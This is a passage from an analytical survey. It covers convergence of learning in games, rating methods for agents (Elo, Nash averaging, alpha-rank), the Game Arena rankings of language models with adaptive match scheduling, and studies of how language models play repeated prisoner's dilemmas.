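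Milionis and colleagues defined convergence by assigning a height to every combination of strategies. The height must change smoothly, fall over time whenever the players are not at equilibrium, and be the same everywhere on the loop of equilibria. Every path would then run downhill to the loop. But the space of all strategies is solid, while a thin band around the loop has a hole in the middle. The flow would have to shrink the solid space into the band without tearing it, which is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its own rim. Play from some starting points must therefore fail to reach equilibrium in this sense.

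Biggar and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only the strictest of several definitions of convergence, so it is too broad to say, as summaries often do, that no learning process leads to equilibrium in every game. A rule that sends the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium reaches it from every starting point in every game. In the game above, however, this rule can carry players from points very close to one equilibrium towards another, so no height of the required kind exists. With small errors, players could drift round the loop indefinitely.

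Games with loops of equilibria are also rare, because they depend on exact ties. In almost every game, a small random change to the payoffs leaves only separate equilibria. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues themselves describe a rule that converges even in the strict sense. The rule is a poor model of learning, though, because someone has to find the equilibrium before the players can move towards it.

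Biggar and colleagues conjecture that computational complexity is the real obstacle to reaching equilibrium. They propose that a rule whose steps are all easy to compute cannot lead to equilibrium in every game unless PPAD problems have efficient solutions. They proved this for one family of rules and a related result for another, but the general conjecture is open. It is hard to prove because each step could be easy to compute even if reaching equilibrium took exponentially many steps.

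Looking for an approximate equilibrium does not fully avoid the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extended the impossibility to strategies with a regret of up to about 0.09, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version also applies to games close to the one above, so it doesn't need exact ties. But it makes the stronger assumption that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

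The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Players who kept switching to random strategies would eventually reach a point near an equilibrium, though this could take exponentially long. This exception matters for simulations because many learning programs explore at random.

Players who never reach equilibrium can still be predictable, because they may follow a simple cycle. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* describes learning as converging to a broader set of states, which players can keep returning to if small errors nudge them along the way. Biggar and colleagues go further and propose defining a game's outcome as wherever a standard learning rule takes the players from each starting point. They conjecture that an efficient method can describe these destinations. If they are right, learning would be easier to predict than equilibrium.

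### When a simulation is close enough

If no derivation is available, a simulation can take its place, but only if it resembles the real system closely enough. In a chaotic system, a small error in the simulated rule does more damage than a single error at the start, because it keeps adding new errors that then grow. If the rule adds an error of η in each unit of time, the total reaches the tolerance Δ after about

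t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λΔ/η).

For the most chaotic row in the rock-paper-scissors table, a forecast with an initial error of 0.001 could reach 75 units of time ahead. Adding the same error in every unit reduced this to 32.

An inaccurate rule can also change the kind of behaviour that appears, and averaging will not correct this. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three models in which players adjust in separate steps: one from biology, one in which players imitate each other, and a standard learning algorithm. As the steps become very small, all three turn into the equation that Sato and colleagues used. With larger steps, they could behave drastically differently, even in symmetric games with two moves per player. A researcher who simulated the wrong model could predict stability where the real players would behave chaotically.

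Computer programs are easier to simulate than people because a researcher can copy a program exactly. The rest of the system is harder to copy. A firm can test its own pricing program in a simulated market, but it has to guess how its rivals' programs learn and how its customers will respond.

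## Ranking agents from match results

A full table of match results is hard to read. With 39 agents it covers 741 pairs, each with its own win rate. A rating system replaces the table with one number per agent, which works well only if those numbers can reproduce the win rates.

### From wins to ratings

Most rating systems use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each agent i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

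P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. With R = 400 log₁₀ γ, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

The predicted result depends only on the gap between the two agents' ratings. A gap of 430 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.075)) = 1/1.084, so the higher-rated agent should win about 92% of the time, counting a draw as half a win.

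The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the rating gap is 191 points. If B has the same advantage over C, then A must lead C by 382 points and beat it at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The model predicts this even if A and C have never played each other.

Chess organisations adjust ratings after every game, because people improve and decline:

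new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result).

With K = 32, a player with a predicted 92% chance of winning gains about 2.5 points for a win and loses about 29.5 for a defeat. A language model with fixed weights does not improve between games, so researchers usually fit ratings to all the results at once, choosing the ratings that make those results most likely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that ratings stop changing when each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Very different tables of results can therefore produce the same ratings if they have the same totals.

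### How many games a comparison takes

Over n games without draws, the win rate of two well-matched agents has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To tell a win rate of 50% + d from 50% with 95% confidence, d must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

n ≥ 0.96 / d².

For a win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is about 2,400.

| Win rate | Gap in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 |
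| 55% | 35 | 384 |
| 60% | 70 | 96 |
| 75% | 191 | 16 |
| 92% | 430 | 6 |

These numbers are minimums. An agent with a true win rate of 52% will finish below 52% about half the time, so a test with 2,400 games will miss the difference about as often. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,900 games. Fewer games are needed when some are drawn, because draws make the scores less variable. If half the games are drawn, the same difference in average score takes half as many games to detect.

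### Removing luck from the results

Many games favour one side. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two edges of a board without seeing their opponent's stones. The player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*). That advantage is worth about 82 Elo points, so an agent that always moved first would look much better than it was.

Giving each agent the same number of games on each side removes this bias. Playing each starting position twice, with the sides swapped, also removes some of the random error. Suppose a deal of cards gives the first seat an advantage of *a* points. An agent that would otherwise score *s* gets *s* + *a* in one game and *s* − *a* in the other, which average to *s*. When Plomecka and colleagues analysed such games as pairs, the uncertainty range became 12% narrower in a bargaining game and 10% narrower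 in poker. Achieving the same improvement by playing more games would have taken about 28% and 23% more games, respectively.

Poker agents are hard to rank from match results because a player can win or lose hundreds of times the standard bet on one hand. Testing Libratus, a program that beat top professionals, took four human players 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method that shortens such tests by estimating how much of each result came from luck and subtracting that amount.

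Suppose a quarter of the remaining cards would help a player. A program estimates that the player's hand is worth 70 chips if one of those cards comes next and −10 chips otherwise, which averages to 10 chips. If a helpful card comes, the method subtracts 60 chips from the player's final result, and if not, it adds 20. These corrections average out to zero (60/4 − 20 × 3/4 = 0), so they favour nobody in the long run, even if the program's estimates are poor. Better estimates remove more of the luck. The method also considers the other hands that a player could have held, since an opponent who could not see the cards would have acted the same way.

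The original method cut the standard deviation to a third, so researchers needed about a tenth as many hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, used a version that made 5,000 hands about as informative as 150,000 without it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) built the method into a public test that lets any agent play against a superhuman poker program.

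### When results run in a circle

Playing more matches does not help if the rating model is wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. When each plays the other two, it wins one match and loses one. Elo gives all three the same rating and so predicts that every match is even, although the winner of each is certain.

Real agents can also have intransitive results. KataGo beats amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to published results for eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network.

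| Result | Actual rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension that gives each agent i two more numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and adds aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ to the rating gap between agents i and j. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. The extension predicts matches better than Elo, but it doesn't put the agents in a single order.

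Elo ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. If an exact copy of C is added and every pair plays equally often, B gains another opponent it nearly always beats, and A gains another it nearly always loses to. An Elo fit then puts B about 90 points above the two copies of C and A about 90 points below them. These ratings predict that B will beat A 74% of the time, but B wins only 1%.

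Someone could therefore raise their agent's rating by entering copies of an agent it beats. Liu, Gemp and colleagues found in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that redundant data can bias Elo rankings of language models even when nobody intends it.

### Alternatives to Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve the problem of copies. It is based on a game in which two people each pick an agent from the table, at random if they like, and the two agents play each other. An equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. It then scores each agent by its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

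If one agent beats all the others, the mixture contains only that agent, and each agent's score is how well it does against that one. In the three-agent cycle, each agent makes up a third of the mixture. Adding a copy of C splits C's third between the two copies, and every agent still scores zero.

The drawback is that a tiny change in the data can change the scores greatly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is very slightly better than A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A is very slightly better than C, A beats everyone, the mixture contains only A, and B's score falls by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points, even though only the result between A and C has changed. By the formula above, it would take nearly a million games to tell whether A wins 50% or 50.1% of its games against C.

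Nash averaging can also determine which tasks count. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing games that were hard for those agents. The human baseline tied for first place, which suggested to them that the usual set of games favoured the programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a ranking may depend on only a few of the tasks, and that users can't give more weight to the tasks they care about. The method is still useful for choosing varied opponents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), researchers applied it to ten trained teams of simulated footballers and kept three whose results formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

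Another method, introduced in *α-Rank* (2019), ranks agents by simulating evolution. All members of a population start with the same agent. Occasionally a member switches to a different agent, and the new agent is likely to spread through the population if it scores better and to die out if it scores worse. The number α sets how strongly the difference in scores affects these odds. Over time the population moves from one agent to another, and the method ranks agents by the share of time the population spends on each. In games with several roles, each role has its own population, and the method ranks combinations of agents, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains.

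Alpha-rank can handle cycles, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, says it is also practical to compute in general games. Nash equilibria are often impractical to compute, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the theory behind alpha-rank requires a high α, which makes the direction of each result matter far more than its size, so a win rate of 51% can count almost as much as one of 99%. This is a problem because researchers rarely know the exact payoffs, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out, and a small sampling error can reverse a close result.

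Alpha-rank doesn't solve the problem of copies either. In the cycle with two copies of C, a population with a high α spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the other three agents. B ranks first because, as under Elo, it has an extra opponent to beat.

Voting-based methods treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. They don't need a common scale for chess wins and poker chips, and an evaluator can give an important task extra votes. But a ranking doesn't record how far apart the agents were, and the vote can still produce cycles. If three games rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority of games put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the result depends on the voting rule.

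No ranking method is best for every purpose, but Elo often does well in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared methods by how far their rankings were from a known correct one. According to Plomecka and colleagues' summary, Elo was a reliable baseline, but another method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did better on real Atari data.

### Where cycles are most common

How much cycles matter depends partly on how strong the agents are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the set of strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because very weak players lose to nearly everyone and near-perfect players rarely lose. It is wide in the middle, where players can have many different weaknesses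 that different opponents can exploit.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape and found it in nine real games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common in the middle of the strength range. A single rating is therefore probably least reliable for agents of middling strength. The KataGo result shows that cycles can also include agents of very different strengths.

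### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 to rank language models by having them play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches, using public harnesses. By the formula above, a hundred games without draws can reliably separate two models only if they are at least about 70 Elo points apart. Fitting all the pairs' results together gives more precise ratings, because each model's games against other opponents also provide evidence of its strength.

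The launch event was a separate chess knockout between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Grok in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. This is good evidence that o3 was stronger than the opponents it met, but a knockout gives little evidence about the order of the other seven, because the second-best model might have met o3 in the opening round. Google therefore excluded the knockout from the rankings.

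In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through discussion. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and the Werewolf tables. The chess table used Elo, and the Werewolf table used an "Equilibrium Rating". Elo requires a winner and a loser for each match, but in Werewolf a whole team wins or loses together. Kelly said the poker table would follow after a tournament that week.

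By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues had results for 39 models in ten games, including chess and poker but not Werewolf. They fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all ten games and gave each game the same total weight, so that poker's 29,932 matches did not outweigh chess's 8,838. These were the top five models:

| Model | Overall | Chess | Poker | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | not rated | 0 |
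| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | not rated | 613 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | not rated | 907 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 439 | 716 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 412 | 488 |

The weakest model in each single-game column is rated zero, so ratings for different games are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra had the highest poker rating, but its uncertainty range overlapped with those of the next two models.

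Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, a game of drawing lines to complete squares. The overall ratings suggest that it would beat Gemini 4 Argon 59% of the time, while the Dots and Boxes ratings suggest that it would lose to Argon 97% of the time in that game. An overall rating is an average over the chosen games, so the tables for individual games are more useful to someone interested in a particular skill.

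The top of the ranking did not depend much on how Plomecka and colleagues combined results from the games. They tried six other methods, including one that averages each model's rank across games, and the same four models took the top four places under five of the six. Under the remaining method, GPT-5.5 moved up to fourth and GPT-6 Astra fell to fifth.

The pool and the harness both affected the ratings. Of the 23 models in an earlier table, 15 stayed unchanged as new ones joined. One of the 15, GPT-5.5, lost 27 rating points, though no unchanged model moved more than one place relative to the others. The remaining eight models switched to an updated harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining the most.

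### Scheduling the matches that are still in doubt

Playing every pair equally often wastes many games on matches whose winner is already clear. Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that spends them where the order is still uncertain. About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches in each game and calculates its confidence that it has each pair in the right order:

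q = Φ(|d| / s),

where d is the estimated gap, s is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of two standard errors gives a q of 97.7%.

Each pair starts with a target number of matches. The scheduler keeps the full target while the confidence q is 95% or lower. Above that, it multiplies the target by 1 − x³, where x rises from 0 to 1 as q goes from 95% to 100%. A target of 100 falls to 78 when q is 98% and to 48 when q is 99%. If later results lower q, the target rises again and play resumes. A new model starts with the full target against every opponent.

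Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. Altogether, the models played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer. At list prices, this reduced the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

The figure of 61.7% is somewhat too high because of a counting error that Plomecka and colleagues disclose. In two of the games, Word Association and Coin Game, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. The scheduler compared each member of one team with each member of the other, so it recorded every match as four results. This halved the calculated standard error, so the scheduler's confidence was too high. For instance, a pair with a true q of about 90% would have appeared to have one of about 99.5%, and the scheduler would have cut its target from 20 matches to 5 when it should have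 kept it at 20.

The error did not affect the other eight games, where the saving was 61.9%. If every scheduled pair in the two team games had played its full allowance, the total saving would have been 53.3%, so the correct total lies between that and 61.7%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate it at 58.9%. The ratings count each team match once, but some pairs stopped playing too early. In simulations of Word Association, the error raised the share of confidently ordered pairs that were in the wrong order from 0.26% to 1.68%.

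Plomecka and colleagues also tested the scheduler on an earlier, completed chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. They replayed it 200 times, each time giving the scheduler the recorded results in a different random order. The scheduler needed an average of 1,462 games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. It found the same top five every time, while even spreading did so 54.5% of the time. It was no better than even spreading at estimating the gaps between models, and it often swapped the top two, which were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament.

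Much of the saving comes from assuming that results are transitive. Matches between A and B and between B and C also reduce the uncertainty about how A compares with C, so the scheduler can stop matches between A and C sooner. In simulations, the saving grew from 61.6% with 10 models to 76.3% with 50, because larger pools have more shared opponents. The simulated results came from a Bradley–Terry model, so they contained no cycles. In a game with many cycles, the estimated order could be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, and the scheduler could stop the matches that would have exposed the mistake. Analysts can check for this by comparing each pair's actual results with the ratings' predictions, but pairs with large rating gaps may have played only a few games.

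## Language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and other simple games, 2023 to 2026

Researchers went back to games with two players and two moves to study how language models play, since a rating only measures how well they score. The payoffs in these games are known, and decades of earlier work describe the main strategies.

### Ten-round games with GPT-4

Akata, Schulz and colleagues set an early pattern in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, posted in 2023 and published in 2025. They described each payoff table in sentences and named the two moves with letters such as J and F. In each of ten rounds, they gave the model the results so far and asked for its next move. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, played 1,224 of these matches across six families of games.

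GPT-4 had the best overall score. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected from round two to the end, as Grim Trigger would. The result held when the researchers changed the letters, the order of the options and the units of payment, except in two versions that paid in coins.

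Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, but in this match defecting also earned more points than forgiving. Mutual cooperation was worth 8 points a round and defecting against a cooperator 10, so GPT-4 scored 90 points over nine rounds by defecting and would have scored 72 by cooperating. Because the program never retaliated, the match alone can't show whether GPT-4 was holding a grudge or exploiting its opponent. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which is the best reply. When told that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection.

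GPT-4 did worse in a game where the players prefer different options but score only if they pick the same one. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

### Seven tournaments with changing populations

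Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced the fixed ten rounds with random endings and let successful strategies multiply. They ran seven tournaments of five phases each, with one run per condition. The first four tournaments combined older or newer models with a termination probability of 10% or 25%. The fifth used 75%, the sixth repeatedly returned a random player to the population, and the seventh consisted mostly of language models.

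After each phase, a formula set the number of copies of each strategy:

new count = old count × (strategy's score per move / average score per move)².

The average gives every surviving strategy equal weight, however many copies it has. Squaring makes small differences matter more, so a score 20% above average multiplies a strategy's count by 1.44. The program then rounds the counts. If the total exceeds 24, it deletes copies of the lowest-scoring strategy until none are left, then moves on to the next lowest. If the total is below 24, it adds copies of the highest scorer.

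Because the number of copies is rounded, a strategy with two copies keeps two unless it scores at least 12% above the average or more than 13% below it. In the 25% tournament with newer models, no count changed in any phase. This shows only that no strategy's score left this range, though Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the condition as an equilibrium "sweet spot". Matches lasted about four rounds on average, which left little room for large differences in score.

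The deletion step probably also sped up the elimination of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini in the 75% tournament. Between the second and third phases, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and the version of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection gained seven copies in total. Three strategies, including the OpenAI model, each lost both copies and a fourth lost one, which is the pattern that deleting the lowest scorers one by one would produce.

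The models were competitive but not outstanding. In the six tournaments with twelve strategies, they ranked between fourth and ninth by score per move. In the 10% tournament with newer models, the biggest winner was a hand-written program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using. It grew from two copies to seven, while the OpenAI model rose to three and the Google model stayed at two.

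The seventh tournament started with 20 agents: four copies each of the two newer models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the estimating program and a random player. It produced 12,355 decisions, more than a third of the study's total. The Google model and the estimating program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and the OpenAI model with three.

### Counting a profile from the records

To compute a conditional cooperation profile, a researcher takes every decision after the first round and sorts it by the outcome of the previous round. Each entry is the number of cooperative moves divided by the number of decisions in that group. If only the opponent defected on 200 occasions, and the model cooperated next on 31 of them, that entry is 31/200, or about 16%. These are the profiles of the two newer models:

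| Model and termination probability | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | All moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10% | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% | 88% |
| OpenAI, 25% | 99.5% | 19% | 56% | 16% | 87% |
| OpenAI, 75% | 100% | 17% | no data | no data | 96% |
| Google, 10% | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% | 85% |
| Google, 25% | 98% | 2% | 13% | 12% | 77% |
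| Google, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

At 10% and 25%, the models behaved almost identically after mutual cooperation and differed mainly after a defection. At 75%, where no threat can make cooperation worthwhile, the Google model cooperated only a few times, always in opening rounds.

The OpenAI model's overall cooperation rate could have risen from 87% to 96% without any change of strategy, although Payne and Alloui-Cros see the rise as a puzzling move in the wrong direction. At a termination probability of 75%, three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth at 10%. A model that opens by cooperating and retaliates later will therefore cooperate in a larger share of its moves when matches are short. The OpenAI model's rate of cooperation after being exploited barely changed (16%, 19% and 17%), so it failed to adapt. Even this comparison is uncertain, because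 the 17% is one cooperative move out of six, and the model made only 194 decisions before it died out.

In the seventh tournament, all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that the Google model realised it was not facing simple programs. However, the prompts never identified the opponent, and three of the four random players had disappeared after the first phase, so there were fewer defections to punish. Forgiveness did rise, with the OpenAI model cooperating after 47% of the rounds in which only its opponent had defected. Earlier rounds in a match could explain some of this, since the four numbers reflect only the previous round.

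### Twenty-five models and three endgames

A much larger study by Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covered 25 models from seven companies, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. The prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination.

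Cooperation rates pooled across ten games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. The models differed much less in games that reward matching another player's choice, so the spread in cooperation doesn't simply reflect general skill at games.

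Two companies' small models moved in opposite directions from one generation to the next:

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Affonso describes the fall for OpenAI's models as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Among the Mini models, the fall is eightfold.

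This study and the 2025 tournaments both tested GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o Mini cooperated more overall in both. The order of the two companies reversed in their next generation of models. Cooperation rates also varied with the conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% or 2% of its moves in the tournaments, depending on the termination probability, and in 28.5% in Affonso's mixture of games. A cooperation rate therefore describes one version of a model under particular conditions and is weak evidence about the company's other models.

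Affonso finds that the company that developed a model predicts cooperation better than the model's size or generation does. The best support comes from Anthropic's four frontier models, which all scored between 69.0% and 71.5%. But these models span only versions 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.8%. The ranges for OpenAI's and Google's models overlap almost completely.

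The gap between Haiku and the frontier Claude models also reflects their different opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had responded to each situation as it did, but met those situations as often as Opus did, it would have cooperated about 14 percentage points more often, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough because a model's own play partly determines how often its opponents cooperate.

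The models' behaviour diverged further when the game had a known ending. Backward induction implies defecting in every round, and Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as an end in itself, while Gemini builds trust in order to exploit it, but both patterns have simpler explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 4.5% of their defections, so it played much like Tit for Tat, and it continued to do so in the last round. Affonso concedes that the model may not apply backward induction here. Gemini's pattern is close to the best reply to Tit for Tat in a ten-round match, which is to cooperate nine times and then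 defect.

Last-round behaviour doesn't divide by company either. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5% in the final round, much as Gemini's did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 61% to 32%.

### Changing the words, the stakes and the language

Match records show a model's strategy only in situations that arose during play. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this limit by describing each possible previous round to a model and asking for its next move 50 times. The prompt called the moves L and R, did not mention a prisoner's dilemma, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how many times out of 50 four of the models cooperated.

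| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's row matches Grim Trigger, the strategy that GPT-4 seemed to follow in 2023. The fifth model, GPT-5, resembled Claude but cooperated only 27 times after exploiting its opponent.

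A player who always defects can exploit Claude's strategy, known as Forgiver. The defector's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. Over each pair of rounds, defecting yields 5 + δ and cooperating yields 3 + 3δ, where δ is the chance of another round, so defecting yields more whenever δ is below 1. Claude kept using Forgiver when Pal and colleagues told it that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the probability rose, as theory predicts. Llama switched to Grim Trigger at every stated probability.

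Adding one sentence to the prompt could completely change a model's strategy. All five models switched to defecting almost always when told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible", and four always cooperated when told to "be a saint". These results mainly show that the models follow instructions. "Play like a pro" is a better test of sensitivity to wording because it gives no clear goal. It barely changed how three of the models played, but Llama began playing Grim Trigger, and Claude began repeating its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switching after scoring 0 or 1.

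Telling a model to maximise its points may not have the same effect in every experimental setup. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, yet the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when each round had a 10% chance of being the last. Their prompt stated that probability and asked for reasons before each move, and either difference could have affected the result.

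Llama 3.3 70B is a starker example. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, but in Affonso's games it cooperated after only 14% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after 22% of their defections. Affonso suggests contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training as the cause. The experimental setup is at least as plausible a cause. Affonso pooled ten different games and, according to the supplementary notes, the letter that stood for cooperation could change between rounds, so a model that lost track of the letters would look contrarian.

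Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves all the equilibria unchanged, so it should not affect a player who cares only about expected points. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, 2026) tested this in 1,800 ten-round games between copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, which the researchers multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. All three models cooperated less at 0.1 than at 1 or 10. A classifier labelled about 49% of GPT-4o's records as unconditional defection at the lowest stakes and 21% at the highest, while Mistral Large barely changed.

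An evolutionary model predicted the opposite. Its players copy higher scorers more reliably when the gaps in scores are large, which helps defection spread. The language models did not copy each other between games, so the mismatch is less surprising. The stakes accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in strategies. Some of this effect could come from how the models handle decimals, since multiplying by 0.1 turns penalties of 2 and 6 into 0.2 and 0.6.

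Huynh and colleagues ran the same games in five languages. Unconditional defection made up 22% of the labelled strategies in English and 30% in Arabic. Native speakers checked that the translations matched, but their checks cannot rule out every difference in tone.

Prompting style also matters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an earlier evolutionary experiment with four newer models and three ways of asking for a strategy. With balanced starting populations and no accidental moves, cooperation prevailed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When starting conditions were biased towards aggression, up to 77% of outcomes for Gemini 2.5 Flash were aggressive. The study finds that outcomes are more closely associated with the company that made the model than with the model's generation. But it tested too few models from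 each company to reliably separate the company's influence from differences between individual models.

### Reasoning or recall

The models' training data included writing about the prisoner's dilemma. When Gemini 2.5 Flash explained a rare cooperative opening in the 75% tournament, it named Tit for Tat, called it highly effective and listed the qualities that Axelrod had praised. It is therefore unclear how much the models work out their moves and how much they repeat familiar advice.

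Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have relied on recall alone. The literature contained no matches against these particular language models, and random players and random endings created far too many possible matches to memorise. Models presumably trained on the same literature also played in different styles.

This is a good argument that the models were not recalling specific matches, but they could still have been applying memorised rules. Tit for Tat needs only the opponent's last move, so a model that has memorised the rule can use it against an unfamiliar opponent. Axelrod's second tournament also had random endings, and the literature explains that short games favour defection. The new tournaments also used Axelrod's payoffs. The Google model's near-total defection when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round matches the literature's advice. The models'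 different styles could come from the further training each company gives its models after they have learned from this literature, which could favour different parts of the same advice.

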